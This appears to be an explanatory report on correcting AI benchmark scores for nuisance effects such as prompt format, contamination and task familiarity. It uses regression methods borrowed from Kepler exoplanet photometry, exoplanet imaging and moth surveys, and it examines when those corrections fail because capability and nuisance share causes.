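# Removing nuisance effects from AI benchmark scores by regression, and when the correction fails

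## What else does a benchmark score measure besides capability?

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks with an agreed way of marking the answers. Researchers run an AI model on it and publish the percentage of correct answers, which readers take as evidence of a broader ability, such as mathematics or programming. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, points out that users and policymakers care whether a system can do mathematics, which determines whether it can file taxes or teach children, much more than they care about any particular mathematics benchmark. Kearns also lists reasons why a score may not reflect the ability. Test questions leak into training data, answer keys contain mistakes, and companies report their results selectively. Paraphrasing a question, or changing the names in an arithmetic problem, can shift performance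 drastically even though the mathematics stays the same.

The ability a benchmark is meant to measure is called the latent capability, which can't be observed directly and has to be inferred from scores. The other influences on a score are called nuisances. Regression, a standard statistical technique, lets evaluators estimate how much the nuisances contribute and subtract that amount. Under certain conditions, the remainder is a better guide to capability than the raw score, but these conditions are demanding and AI models often don't meet them.

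### A score as a sum

Take one model that scores 72 per cent on a mathematics test. The simplest way to write that score as a mixture is

Y = Q + f(N)

where Y is the observed score, Q is the capability, N is the nuisance and f is the rule that converts nuisance into points. The equation comes from Schölkopf, Hogg and colleagues (2015), in *Removing systematic errors for exoplanet search via latent causes*, who used it to clean telescope measurements of stars by a method they named half-sibling regression. If a helpful prompt added 7 points to the model's score, then f(N) = 7 and Q = 65. If a confusing answer format cost it 3 points, then f(N) = −3 and Q = 75. Both stories fit a score of 72 equally well.

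The plus sign is a substantial assumption, because it means that a nuisance adds the same number of points whatever the model's capability. This cannot be quite true of percentages, since no prompt can add 7 points to a score of 98. But some restriction of this kind is unavoidable. Schölkopf and colleagues note that if a nuisance switches at random between enough different rules for turning Q into Y, no data set of a given size would yield reliable information about Q. Even with the additive equation, their method recovers Q only up to a constant. That is enough to rank models, since the constant moves them all equally, but not to claim that a model "really" solves 65 per cent of the problems.

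Psychologists have used a simpler relative of this equation since the early twentieth century. Classical test theory treats a score as a true score plus random error, where the error averages zero and has no correlation with the true score. Jo and Wilson (2026), in *Position*, argue that this is a fairly reasonable picture of human test-takers and a bad one of AI models, whose errors shift systematically with wording, settings and context. They propose a longer sum for the score φ on question i:

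φᵢ = θᵢ + s(xᵢ) + r(h) + g(c) + … + εᵢ

Here θᵢ is the capability on that question, s(xᵢ) is the effect of its phrasing, r(h) is the effect of settings such as how randomly the model chooses words, and g(c) is the effect of context, such as the standing instructions before the question. The dots stand for any other influences that nobody has listed yet. The terms between θᵢ and εᵢ together make up f(N), and only εᵢ is random error.

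A similar split appears when AI models judge other models' answers. *CARE* (2026) treats the judges' grades as the result of a hidden quality factor, also written Q, and hidden influences that several judges share. Because both are hidden, the analyst needs further evidence or assumptions to decide which recovered factor is quality. The same problem arises with ordinary benchmarks.

### Prediction and residual

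Suppose an evaluator tests two models with a bare prompt and two others with a prompt that includes four worked examples. The number of worked examples is a nuisance covariate, meaning a measured variable that affects or correlates with the score but is not part of the capability of interest.

| Model | Worked examples | Score | Prediction | Residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 52 | 56 | −4 |
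| B | 0 | 60 | 56 | +4 |
| C | 4 | 61 | 64 | −3 |
| D | 4 | 67 | 64 | +3 |

Regression estimates the average of one variable at each value of another. The models with the bare prompt average 56 and the models with worked examples average 64, so the best-fitting line is 56 plus 2 points per example. The height of the line is the prediction. The residual is the score minus the prediction, and it serves as the estimate of capability:

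Q̂ = Y − E[Y|X]

X is the covariate, and E[Y|X] is the average score at a given value of X. Model D ranks first and model B third on raw scores, but B ranks first on residuals.

The subtraction relies on the assumption that capability is unrelated to the number of examples. If so, the number of examples cannot help to predict capability, and any part of the score it does predict must be nuisance. But suppose the evaluator gave worked examples to C and D because they were newer models that accept longer prompts, and the newer pair is 4 points more capable on average. Half of the 8-point gap is then capability. Each example is worth one point rather than two, so the right corrected scores for C and D are 57 and 63, which puts D back ahead of B, at 60. The numbers in the table are the same in both cases, so choosing the right ranking requires knowing how the evaluator assigned the prompts, which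 is not in the data. Schölkopf and colleagues accept the same limit. They say one can hope to remove only noise that is independent of the signal, since otherwise it is unclear which is which.

### Confounders, mediators and colliders

Whether subtracting a variable's effect helps depends on the variable's place among the causes of the score. Researchers work this out with causal diagrams, which draw an arrow from each cause to its effect. When evaluators compare models, the cause they care about is usually the choice of model or training method, and the outcome is the score. Medicine has clearer examples, so it is easier to start there.

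A confounder is a common cause of two variables that makes them vary together. Glymour (2026), in *Causal inference methods for systematic reviews*, describes a 1986 comparison of treatments for kidney stones. Open surgery cleared 93 per cent of small stones, against 87 per cent for a less invasive procedure, and 73 per cent of large stones, against 69 per cent. But when all patients were pooled, the less invasive procedure looked better, by 83 per cent to 78. Stone size affected both the choice of treatment and the chance of success, because doctors tended to use the less invasive procedure on smaller stones, which were easier to clear. Adjusting for stone size, by comparing patients with stones of similar size, removes the distortion. Computing power can be a confounder in AI. If the developers who use a new training method also have more computing power, an evaluator who wants to judge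 the method should adjust for that difference.

A mediator is a variable through which a cause has part of its effect. Exercise reduces the risk of a heart attack partly by lowering cholesterol, so a study that adjusts for cholesterol removes part of the benefit of exercise. Answer length can also be a mediator, when training makes a model's answers longer and the people who rate them like long answers. Subtracting the effect of length then removes part of training's effect on the rating, which is right only if the evaluator does not want that part to count.

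*Not always towards the null* (Smit, Boroumand and colleagues, 2026) shows that mistakenly adjusting for a variable that carries part of an effect can inflate the estimate or reverse its sign, although analysts often assume it only makes the effect look smaller. In the paper's simulation, more educated women have a risk of breast cancer 2 percentage points higher than less educated women, and adjusting for smoking increases the difference to 13 points. Education reduces smoking, and smoking raises the risk, so the adjustment removes a path that made the total difference smaller. Similarly, if a training method shortens answers and raters prefer long ones, adjusting for length will make the method look better than its total effect on ratings.

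A collider is a common effect of two variables. Adjusting for a collider, or selecting cases by it, creates an association between its causes even if they were unrelated. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, for example, both severe illness and work in health care made people more likely to get a test. Glymour describes how health workers in studies of tested people seemed to have some protection against severe disease. They had none; many were in the sample because of their jobs, not because they were very ill. A leaderboard that lists only models above some score would create a similar association between capability and contamination (the presence of actual test questions or answers in a model's training data), because both raise the score. A listed model whose score was not raised by contamination must be capable enough to pass the cutoff, so the two will look negatively related among listed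 models even if they are unrelated in general.

Neither correlations between variables nor the order in which they were recorded can reliably sort them into these types. *A Crash Course in Good and Bad Control* (Cinelli, Forney and Pearl, 2019) uses small diagrams to show that adjusting for a variable recorded before the treatment can bias an estimate that was sound without the adjustment. It also describes a harmless case, in which a variable affects the outcome but has no link to the cause of interest. Adjusting for that variable introduces no bias and makes the estimate more precise. Evaluators would like every nuisance to be of this kind, and they can achieve this for some nuisances.

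### Who sets the nuisance

The evaluator chooses the prompt's format, its length and the model's settings, so they can make these independent of capability, for example by running every model under every format or by assigning formats at random. In the example above, testing all four models both with and without worked examples would have shown which of the two explanations was true. But the evaluator cannot ensure that a format has the same effect on every model. If one developer trained its model on prompts in exactly that format, f differs between models, and part of the nuisance comes from training.

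Item artefacts are flaws and quirks that a test's authors introduce, such as wrong entries in the answer key, ambiguous questions and habits of phrasing. An evaluator who downloads the test inherits them. Authors usually write questions without a particular model in mind, so it is often reasonable to assume that the artefacts are independent of capability. This assumption fails when authors discard the questions that some existing model answers correctly, because the remaining questions are then unusually hard for that model. Even artefacts that are independent of capability do not necessarily cancel out over many questions. Jo and Wilson observe that a benchmark normally has one phrasing per question, and that the same people or software produced them all, so the quirks can push scores in the same direction. A second benchmark may not help much either, since *AI Cartography* (2026) reports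 artefacts that are shared across benchmarks.

Training affects a model's answer length, contamination and task familiarity. Task familiarity is how well training has prepared the model for the form and type of a test, as distinct from the capability tested. Developers can build it without cheating. In *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2024) call it "training on the test task" when developers use knowledge of the evaluation task during training, for example by mixing question-and-answer templates into the training text. They regard such practices as acceptable or at least unavoidable, unlike training on the test questions themselves.

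An evaluator can neither make these nuisances independent of capability nor safely assume that they are. The same training run produced both, and it is over by the time the evaluator sees the model. More training text teaches a model more, and it is also more likely to contain exercises that resemble the test, a link that Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues allow for in their causal diagram. The nuisance is also often hard to measure. Developers can check their own training data for test items. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026), for example, describes a comparison of all 1,535 of its training tasks with 3,251 test items from 12 groups of benchmarks, in search of copies and close paraphrases. Outsiders generally cannot run such a check. Zhang, Klyman and colleagues (2025) note in *Position* that most models come with no public statistics on the overlap between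 training and test data, and that third parties have no access to the training data needed to compute them.

The effects of training and wording also overlap. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) describes scores as a mixture of memorisation, generalisation and reliance on surface patterns, and reports that a model's sensitivity to changes in wording correlates with its level of contamination. An evaluator who adjusts for wording may therefore be partly adjusting for training, which brings its own difficulties.

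### Which capability?

So far this report has used Q for "capability" as if everyone agreed on what capability is. Jo and Wilson's main complaint is that evaluators do not say what they mean by it. They argue that a score is not a direct measurement, and that anyone who reads it as evidence of capability has already adopted some theory of what capability is. For example, two models with equal scores are equally capable if capability is the average proportion of correct answers. They may not be equally capable under item response theory, which estimates ability together with the properties of each question, because their mistakes can fall on questions that carry different weight. Jo and Wilson's tests on rephrased questions show that such choices change the conclusions. They accept that benchmarks can be legitimate engineering tools for quick iteration, but reject the claim that such tools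 need no theory. They seem right that users of these tools still make assumptions about which variation is noise, and that those assumptions matter once someone quotes the score as evidence of scientific progress.

Defining capability requires choosing test conditions as well as a statistical theory. A model might answer 40 per cent of a test correctly with an ordinary prompt, 55 per cent with the best known prompt, and 70 per cent after further training on similar questions. A hospital that will use the model as released, with ordinary prompts, should care about the 40 per cent score. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) cites a philosophical definition under which a system has a capability if it would reliably succeed when it "tried". The 55 per cent score is closer to this definition, because failure under a poor prompt does not show that the ability is missing.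 The 70 per cent score is close to what Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2025), in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, call model potential, which they measure by giving every model the same task-specific training before the test. This score is more useful to a company that plans to train the model further on its own data.

Whether task familiarity belongs to Q or N depends on which of these meanings of capability is used. For the hospital it belongs to Q, since a model that already knows the form of the task will do the job better on the first day, and an analyst who subtracts familiarity will understate what the hospital is getting. For the company it belongs to N, because the company's own training will supply the familiarity anyway. Smit and colleagues make the general point for medicine that one can judge whether an analyst has adjusted too much only against a stated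 target quantity. Regressing scores on prompt format creates another problem, because it estimates how a model does at a typical format, whereas the best-prompt meaning of capability requires the model's maximum score over formats, and a model with a good average may not have the highest maximum.

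## How do astronomers subtract errors they cannot measure directly?

An evaluator can regress scores on the number of worked examples in a prompt because that number is known, but many nuisances are not recorded. Astronomers who search for planets around other stars have this problem because their telescopes' errors have too many causes to track. They can use half-sibling regression to estimate such an error from other measurements that contain the same error.

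### A signal smaller than the error

NASA's Kepler space telescope, launched in 2009, recorded the brightness of about 150,000 stars every half hour for four years. In a transit, a planet passes in front of its star and blocks a little of the light. Seen from far away, the Earth would dim the Sun by less than one part in 10,000, for less than half a day once a year. The transit would be visible from only about half a per cent of directions. Smith, Stumpe and colleagues (2012), in *Kepler Presearch Data Conditioning II*, say the search requires a precision of 20 parts per million over six and a half hours.

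Kepler's errors are at least as large as this signal. The main one is pointing jitter. When the telescope shifts by about a hundredth of a pixel, a star's light spreads differently over the detector's pixels, and the star seems to brighten or fade because some pixels are more sensitive than others. Heat also distorts the telescope. Once a month Kepler turned to send data to Earth, which warmed a different side of it, and Smith and colleagues could see the effect in the measurements for about three days afterwards. Kepler's engineers recorded some of these influences, and the first version of the standard correction used detector temperatures and the stars' positions as covariates. But Wang, Hogg and colleagues (2015) write in *A Causal, Data-Driven Approach to Modeling the Kepler Data* that unknown or untracked changes in pointing and temperature still seem to limit the precision, along with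 the stars' own variability.

Observing all the stars at once with one telescope helps astronomers identify errors they cannot measure directly. Two stars whose light falls on the same detector chip may be light years apart, so neither can affect the other, and a planet that crosses one does not dim the other. Yet their recorded brightness often rises and falls together. On the channel most sensitive to heat, Smith and colleagues compared 1,864 targets and found that nearly all the correlations were close to 1 in absolute value. Variation shared by so many distant stars almost certainly comes from the telescope.

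The method's name comes from treating causes as parents. The parents of the target star's measured brightness, Y, are the star's true brightness, Q, and the telescope's errors, N. The parents of another star's measured brightness, X, are that star's own light and the same errors N. X and Y share only one parent, so they are half-siblings, and X is called a sibling measurement.

### Deriving the estimator

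Schölkopf and colleagues start from the additive equation Y = Q + f(N), and they published a journal version of the work a year later (Schölkopf, Hogg and colleagues (2016), in *Modeling Confounding by Half-Sibling Regression*). Nobody observes Q or N. The astronomer sees only Y and X, and takes the average of both sides of the equation at a given value of X:

E[Y|X] = E[Q|X] + E[f(N)|X]

If X is independent of Q, then knowing X does not change the expected value of Q, so E[Q|X] is the constant E[Q]. Everything in the prediction that varies must then come from the telescope. Subtracting the prediction from the measurement gives

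Q̂ = Y − E[Y|X] = (Q − E[Q]) + (f(N) − E[f(N)|X])

The first bracket is the true signal, shifted by a constant. The second is whatever part of the error X fails to predict. Suppose that X predicts the error perfectly, which means that f(N) = ψ(X) for some function ψ. Then E[f(N)|X] is just f(N), the second bracket is zero, and

Q̂ = Q − E[Q]

This recovery is exact, up to a constant, for every measurement, not only on average. Schölkopf and colleagues remark that this may sound too good to be true, and that in practice the accuracy depends on how well the assumptions hold.

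Additivity is the least realistic of these assumptions for Kepler. A planet blocks a fraction of the star's light, so it multiplies the brightness, whereas some detector noise adds to it. Schölkopf and colleagues compromise by dividing the residual by the prediction, which expresses the residual as a fraction of the expected brightness.

The independence of X and Q matters more. Without it, E[Q|X] varies with X and the subtraction removes part of the signal. Astronomers can defend the assumption on physical grounds, since the stars are light years apart. Other users of the method have weaker grounds for it. *Towards personalized epigenomics* applies the method to measurements of chemical marks on the proteins that package DNA, and explicitly calls the independence of the true signal from the background measurement a "simplifying assumption". Independence is similarly hard to defend when one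 benchmark is used as the sibling of another, because a capable model tends to do well on both.

X must also carry information about the error N. It can be an effect of N, a cause of N, or anything else correlated with N, as long as it is independent of Q. For example, X could be the wind speed at a ground-based telescope, or the number of worked examples in a prompt if an evaluator assigned the prompts at random. Ordinary regression on a measured nuisance therefore uses the same formula as regression on a sibling measurement, and the proof covers both.

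### How much error remains

X rarely predicts the error perfectly. The derivation already contains the mistake that remains, f(N) − E[f(N)|X]. At any given value of X, this is the distance of f(N) from its own average, so its mean square is the variance of f(N) at that value. Averaging over all values of X gives the error formula:

E[(Q̂ − (Q − E[Q]))²] = E[Var(f(N)|X)]

Q does not appear on the right-hand side, so the remaining error is just as large for a faint signal as for a strong one. The right-hand side also cannot exceed Var(f(N)), the error without any correction. So if the assumptions hold and the astronomer knows the true regression function, a sibling that carries no information about N does not increase the error. But analysts must estimate that function from limited data, and this turned out to cause much of the trouble.

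The case where every variable follows a normal distribution and all effects are linear shows how the formula behaves. Let f(N) = N with a variance of 1, and let the sibling measurement be X = N + R, where R is the other star's own variation. R has an average of zero and a variance of 0.25, and Q, N and R are all independent. The best prediction of N is then

E[N|X] = X · Var(N) / (Var(N) + Var(R)) = 0.8X

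The regression subtracts only four fifths of X because some of the variation in X belongs to the other star. The remaining error is

Var(N|X) = Var(N) · Var(R) / (Var(N) + Var(R)) = 0.25 / 1.25 = 0.2

Regression on one sibling thus reduces the mean squared error from 1 to 0.2. Subtracting all of X would have left an error of 0.25, because the estimate would have included all of the other star's variation.

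More siblings help because their own variations tend to cancel. With d siblings of this kind, the average of their measurements has a variance around N of 0.25/d, and the error becomes 1/(1 + 4d). Four siblings reduce it to 1/17, or about 0.06. But the siblings' variations must be independent of one another to cancel this way. The last column of the table shows what happens if all the siblings share half the variance of R, though it is still unrelated to N and Q.

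| Sibling measurements | Error if their own variations are independent | Error if half of that variance is shared |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.200 | 0.200 |
| 4 | 0.059 | 0.135 |
| 16 | 0.015 | 0.117 |
| 150 | 0.002 | 0.112 |

In the last column, the error never falls below 1/9 no matter how many siblings the analyst adds, so 150 similar siblings leave a larger error than four independent ones.

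Schölkopf and colleagues prove more general versions of both effects. Under some technical conditions, the error goes to zero as a sibling's own variation shrinks, and also as the number of siblings grows, even if each sibling responds to N differently. In simulations with randomly chosen S-shaped response functions and only 200 data points per run, their estimates of Q improved as the theory predicts.

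### The system for Kepler

The working system, called the Causal Pixel Model, corrects each pixel of the target star separately. It predicts the pixel's brightness as a weighted sum of about 4,000 other pixels, which belong to roughly 150 other stars. These stars are on the same chip as the target, because errors differ between chips, and they are the closest to it in brightness, because very bright stars overload their pixels and spill signal into neighbouring ones. They must also be at least 20 pixels away, so that stray light from the target cannot reach them.

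Schölkopf and colleagues fit the weights separately for each month of data, which contains about 1,300 exposures. That leaves about three times as many weights as data points. An ordinary least-squares fit could reproduce the target's brightness curve exactly, including any planet, and the residual would be zero. To prevent this they use L2 regularisation, which adds a penalty for large weights to the quantity that the fit minimises:

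Σₜ (Yₜ − Σⱼ aⱼXⱼₜ)² + λ Σⱼ aⱼ²

Here t indexes exposures, j indexes predictor pixels, aⱼ is the weight on pixel j, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. They chose λ by cross-validation, testing how well the model fitted with each candidate value predicts data left out of the fit. They tried nonlinear regression too, but it did no better, perhaps because the large set of predictor pixels already includes enough that respond to the telescope much as the target does.

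The penalty alone does not stop the fit from removing the dip in brightness that a planet causes, so Wang and colleagues also exclude nearby exposures. To predict a pixel at one moment, they fit the weights only to exposures more than 9 hours earlier or later. A dip of up to 9 hours then can't influence the prediction for any moment inside it. When they inserted artificial dips into real data, an ordinary fit removed much of the dip, while the fit with the exclusion window preserved its depth. This method requires a separate regression for every pixel at every exposure, or about a billion weights per star. Three months of data on one star took about seven hours to process on a single processor core.

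The predictors also include the target star's own brightness at the three nearest exposures on either side that fall outside the 9-hour window. These are not half-siblings, since they contain the target's own light. The developers add them to remove the star's natural variation, which planet hunters don't need. The extra predictors are safe as long as brightness more than 9 hours away carries no information about a transit. Wang and colleagues warn that the settings could erase the transits of planets with short orbits, because those transits recur within the month of data used for the fit.

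Kepler's standard software, Presearch Data Conditioning, also relies on errors that stars share, but it guards against overfitting differently. It extracts eight common patterns from a set of quiet stars and fits only those. It also keeps each star's fit within reasonable bounds, based on how stars on the same channel typically respond. Smith and colleagues explain why these bounds are necessary with the example of a telescope that slowly goes out of focus, which should make every star appear to fade. If one star really brightens over the same period, least squares may fit the focus pattern to that star with the wrong sign and subtract the real brightening, because the two trends coincide.

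Schölkopf and colleagues compared their method with the standard software on 1,000 stars, half drawn at random from the whole Kepler catalogue and half from stars like the Sun. They measured the noise that would obscure a 12-hour transit, and their method left less of it overall. This is weaker evidence than it looks. Wang and colleagues, describing the same comparison, say they removed the 100 most variable stars before comparing the noise. They also say the comparison is unfair because the standard software tries to preserve the stars' natural variation and their method does not. A method can also reduce noise by destroying the signal. Wang and colleagues give the extreme case of a filter that smooths over a half-hour window, the length of one exposure, and removes any planet's signal along with all the noise. The comparison supports using the method to find planets, but does not show that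 it is a better general correction of Kepler's data.

### Why real variation disappeared

The system removed more than its developers intended. They expected it to remove the target star's natural variation when the predictors included the target's own past and future measurements, but Wang and colleagues report that it also removed some when the predictors were only other stars. In theory, this should not happen, because a distant star contains no information about how the target varies.

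Schölkopf and colleagues attribute the loss to confounding by time. If two stars both brighten steadily for a month, their curves correlate perfectly in that month's data, although neither star affects the other and they may diverge the month after. A month contains 1,300 exposures, but for a trend this slow they amount to little more than one independent observation. Two stars that pulsate at slightly different frequencies can also correlate closely for most of a month. Some of the 150 stars available to the regression are likely to resemble the target, and subtracting their contribution weakens the target's real variation. An analyst who knows the shared cause can sometimes correct for it with further assumptions.

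Wang and colleagues describe the same loss as overfitting. The 9-hour window prevents it for shorter changes, but a trend that lasts for weeks is present on both sides of the window and so enters the fit. Transits are mostly preserved because they are brief and rare, so a chance match with another star is very unlikely. But just outside a deep transit, the data used for the fit include the dip, and the predicted brightness comes out slightly too low.

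Astronomers looking for planets treat the lost variation as a nuisance, but it is what those who study stars most want to measure. Similarly, some benchmark users treat task familiarity as a nuisance, while others count it as part of capability.

The method became more valuable when Kepler's errors grew much larger. By May 2013 two of the four reaction wheels that steadied the telescope had failed, and NASA continued with the remaining two. *From Statistical to Causal Learning* (2022) describes the larger errors as "a godsend" for a technique designed to remove them. *Causality for Machine Learning* (2019) reports that the group's work included the first detection of the planet K2-18b, and that four years later other astronomers reported traces of water in its atmosphere. That search fitted the errors and the transits together instead of subtracting the errors first, so it is better evidence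 for using other stars as predictors than for the simple residual. *The unpopular Package* (2021) applies the pixel model to TESS, the space telescope that NASA built to continue the search across the whole sky.

### Taking pictures of planets

Kepler detected planets indirectly, from the dimming of their stars. Some telescopes on the ground can photograph planets directly, but the star is 1,000 to 10,000 times brighter than even a hot, giant planet. Turbulence in the atmosphere and tiny imperfections in the optics scatter the star's light into spots called speckles, which look much like planets. Gebhard, Bonse and colleagues (2022), in *Half-sibling regression meets exoplanet imaging*, adapted the method to remove speckles.

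They predict each pixel of the image from other pixels over a night's observation. They exclude pixels within a radius of 9 pixels, because light from the same planet could reach them. The most useful predictors are on the opposite side of the star, at the same distance from it. According to optical theory, speckles should be partly symmetrical about the star, whereas a planet has no counterpart on the other side. When Gebhard and colleagues included all the permitted pixels in the regression, it often gave the largest weights to that opposite region.

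The plain version of the method still removed a substantial part of the planets' light, partly through overfitting and partly because it subtracted the constant E[Q], the planet's average light at a pixel. This constant is harmless in the proof, but here it makes the planet look dimmer. The Earth's rotation makes a planet move in an arc across the image, so it spends only part of the time on any one pixel. Suppose it is there for a quarter of the exposures and adds 8 units of light each time. The average over all the exposures is 2, and the regression includes this average in its estimate of the noise. The residual is then 6 when the planet is present and −2 when it is not. The final image combines only the moments when the planet is present at each pixel along its path, so it shows a planet of brightness 6 instead of 8. Kepler's analysts could ignore this effect because a ten-hour transit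 takes up only about 1.4 per cent of a month. A bright planet also distorts the regression weights, because the fit adjusts them to match the planet's light using pixels that contain none of it.

Gebhard and colleagues fix this by either leaving out the exposures in which the planet would be on the pixel or adding the planet's expected light to the regression and subtracting only the noise part. Both methods require knowing when the planet crosses the pixel. This is unknown in a blind search, so they try 32 possible times for each pixel and check whether the pixels along the implied arc agree. Where the pixels disagree, they keep the regression without either fix.

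They tested the method on four sets of images from the Very Large Telescope in Chile, which contain seven images of known planets. They compared it with principal component analysis, a popular technique that finds the patterns responsible for most of the variation between exposures and subtracts them. Their score is the negative logarithm of the false-positive fraction, so each extra point means noise alone would be ten times less likely to produce so strong a signal. Both versions of their method scored higher than principal component analysis for all seven. In one set, the score for the planet around Beta Pictoris rose from 9.8 to about 20.

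Separate tests with artificial planets measured how faint a planet the method could find, which cannot be inferred from a high score for a known planet. The limits were similar or better in almost all cases, and the largest improvement was more than one magnitude, a factor of about 2.5 in brightness. The method also recovered brightness well for Beta Pictoris, with estimates 0 to 11 per cent above the published values. For the companion of another star, R Coronae Australis, the estimates were only 46 to 75 per cent of the published value used for comparison, although the published values for that object disagree with one another.

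Principal component analysis can remove more than 95 per cent of a planet's signal close to the star, according to Bonse, Gebhard and colleagues (2024) in *Use the 4S (Signal-Safe Speckle Subtraction)*. With enough components, it learns the shape of the telescope's image of a point of light, which is also the shape of a planet's image. They built a related method that limits this loss by restricting the weights in the noise model, and used it to find the planet AF Lep b in images taken in 2011, eleven years before the planet was discovered.

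Gebhard and colleagues also used weather conditions such as wind speed and air pressure as predictors, because these influence the speckles but have no connection with the planet. Adding them raised the scores for all seven images, though it hardly changed how faint a planet the method could detect in tests on time-averaged data. It also risked subtracting the planet itself. In one case, a component of the wind speed happened to have a correlation of 0.98 with the light that a planet would have produced in a certain pixel. The team therefore drops any weather variable whose correlation with the expected planet signal exceeds 0.3 in either direction. They know the expected signal in advance because the Earth's rotation determines how a planet's light must rise and fall in each pixel. Evaluators have no such template for how capability should vary from one AI model to the next.

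## What goes wrong when capability and nuisance share a cause?

Astronomers can predict a target star's measurements from those of distant stars and subtract the prediction, because a distant star carries no information about the target's own light. An AI evaluator would probably use other benchmarks in the same way. One model's scores on different benchmarks should share some errors, since the prompt format and marking software are often the same, but they also share the model's general ability. If the evaluator predicts a mathematics score from the model's scores in programming, science and general knowledge, and keeps the residual, the subtraction removes ability along with error.

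### Why other benchmarks make poor siblings

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, compared how 17 benchmarks rank models and found a median correlation of 0.73 between pairs. Picking a sibling benchmark from a different field hardly helps, because the median was still 0.68 for benchmarks in different categories, such as mathematics and coding, compared with 0.79 within a category. In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, Krakauer (2026) found an average correlation of 0.82 among eight benchmarks. For 19 models scored on the same five benchmarks, a single weighted sum of the scores accounted for 90 per cent of the variation. In *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026) also found one general factor in the scores of 156 models on 10 benchmarks.

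Suppose that each score is the sum of general ability and a part specific to that benchmark, that all these parts are independent, and that any two scores have a correlation of 0.82. A raw score then has a correlation of 0.91 with general ability. This falls to 0.28 after the evaluator subtracts what one other benchmark predicts, to 0.10 with four other benchmarks, and to 0.03 with sixteen. Unlike the extra stars in Kepler's correction, extra benchmarks make this correction worse, because together they measure general ability more precisely and the regression removes more of it.

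This is the worst case, since it assumes that benchmarks share nothing but ability. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* considers two explanations for the overlap. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on tasks that seem unrelated. In a "contingent" world, developers work separately on many unrelated abilities because customers want all of them, and some of that work could be practice for the tests themselves. Benchmark scores would look much the same in both worlds, and regression cannot distinguish these causes. *The Epistemology behind Covariate Adjustment* (2024) argues that adjustment in general removes all the correlation that variables share, whatever caused it, and that the analyst cannot tell how much of the removed correlation came from the confounder.

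The scores left after the correction are hard to interpret as a cleaner measure of anything. In Epoch AI's data, the main component explained about half the variation, and the second largest was only borderline significant. The second component was high for models that are good at operating computers but bad at vision and advanced mathematics. It was named "Claudiness" because the five models with the highest values were all versions of Anthropic's Claude. An evaluator who subtracted general ability from a mathematics score might therefore measure the developer's priorities.

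Krakauer also removed the main component, and found that 7 of the 10 correlations between benchmarks were then negative. The correlation between GSM8K, a test of school arithmetic, and GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science, became −0.80. Krakauer interprets this as specialisation that general ability had masked, but removing the component would produce much of the negative correlation even without specialisation. The five benchmarks have nearly equal weights in the main component, so the remainders of a model's five scores must add up to roughly zero, and a positive remainder on one test must be offset by negative remainders on others. If the remainders vary about equally across benchmarks, their average correlation must be close to −0.25, and Krakauer's average is −0.24.

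Some pairs of benchmarks look unrelated. Krakauer reports a correlation of only 0.04 between HumanEval, a programming test, and MMLU-Pro, a hard test of general knowledge. But a benchmark that does not correlate with the target cannot predict the target's errors either, so subtracting its prediction leaves the target's scores almost unchanged.

### Counting moths

Ecologists have a similar problem, which one group has partly solved. In surveys for the Discover Life project, volunteers and experts use artificial light to attract moths to a white surface, where they photograph and count them. Fewer moths come to the light when the moon is bright, so the counts of many species drop together. Half-sibling regression, with one species as the target and the others as siblings, would remove this effect, but it would also remove the seasonal changes that the species share.

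Suppose species A averages 10 moths a night in May and 40 in July, and species B averages 20 and 60. A regression of A on B, fitted to a whole year of counts, will predict roughly 10 for A when B is 20 and 40 when B is 60. The residuals are about zero in both months, so they don't show that A is more common in July than in May.

Shankar, Sheldon and colleagues (2019), in *Three-quarter Sibling Regression for Denoising Observational Data*, avoid this by adding the shared cause to the regression and then putting its effect back:

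Q̂₁ = Y₁ − E[Y₁|X,Y₂] + E[Y₁|X]

Y₁ is the count of the target species, Q₁ is the true number the count should reflect, and Y₂ is the counts of the other species. X is now the observed common cause, here the day of the year, although it stood for the sibling measurement in the astronomers' formula. Without X, the formula is the half-sibling estimator plus a constant.

They fit a seasonal curve to each species and take the residuals. They then subtract the part of the target's residual that the other species' residuals predict, which keeps the seasonal difference between May and July. Suppose that on one moonlit July night the counts are 28 for A, the target, and 42 for B, which are 12 and 18 below their July averages. If a shortfall in B usually comes with one half as large in A, the regression attributes 9 of A's 12 missing moths to poor detection, and the corrected count is 37.

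The name comes from animal breeding, where three-quarter siblings share one parent and their other parents are siblings. The two counts share the disturbance N as a parent. Their other parents are the true numbers of the two species, which are siblings because the season influences both.

### What the two theorems assume

Shankar and colleagues prove two theorems about this estimator. Both assume that Q₁ is independent of Y₂ given X, meaning that once the date is known, the other species' counts carry no further information about the target's true numbers. This rules out direct effects of one species on another. It also rules out any common cause not included in X, and ecologists have to judge from their knowledge of the species whether that is plausible.

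The first theorem also assumes that E[Y₁|X] = E[Q₁|X], which means that the counts are right on average at every date. It concludes that the correction cannot increase the mean squared error:

E[(Q̂₁ − Q₁)²] ≤ E[(Y₁ − Q₁)²]

The proof starts from the raw error, Y₁ − Q₁. Subtracting this error's average at each value of X and Y₂ cannot increase the mean squared error. Under the two assumptions, that average is E[Y₁|X,Y₂] − E[Y₁|X], which is the amount the estimator subtracts.

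The second theorem gives the size of the error that remains. It keeps the assumption about Q₁ and Y₂, and replaces the other one with two new ones: the disturbance is additive, so that Y₁ = Q₁ + f(N), and N is independent of X. Then

E[(Q̂₁ − Q₁ − E[f(N)])²] = E[Var(f(N)|X,Y₂)]

This is the astronomers' error formula with the date added. If X and Y₂ together determine the disturbance, the right-hand side is zero and the method recovers Q₁ up to a constant. To see why N must be independent of X, substitute the additive equation into the estimator:

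Q̂₁ = Q₁ + (f(N) − E[f(N)|X,Y₂]) + E[f(N)|X]

The last term is constant if N is independent of X. Otherwise it varies with X, and the estimate for each date includes the average disturbance for that date. Moonlight is nearly independent of the date, because the phases of the moon fall on different dates each year. Cloud would depend more on the date in a place where some months are much cloudier than others.

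### How well it worked

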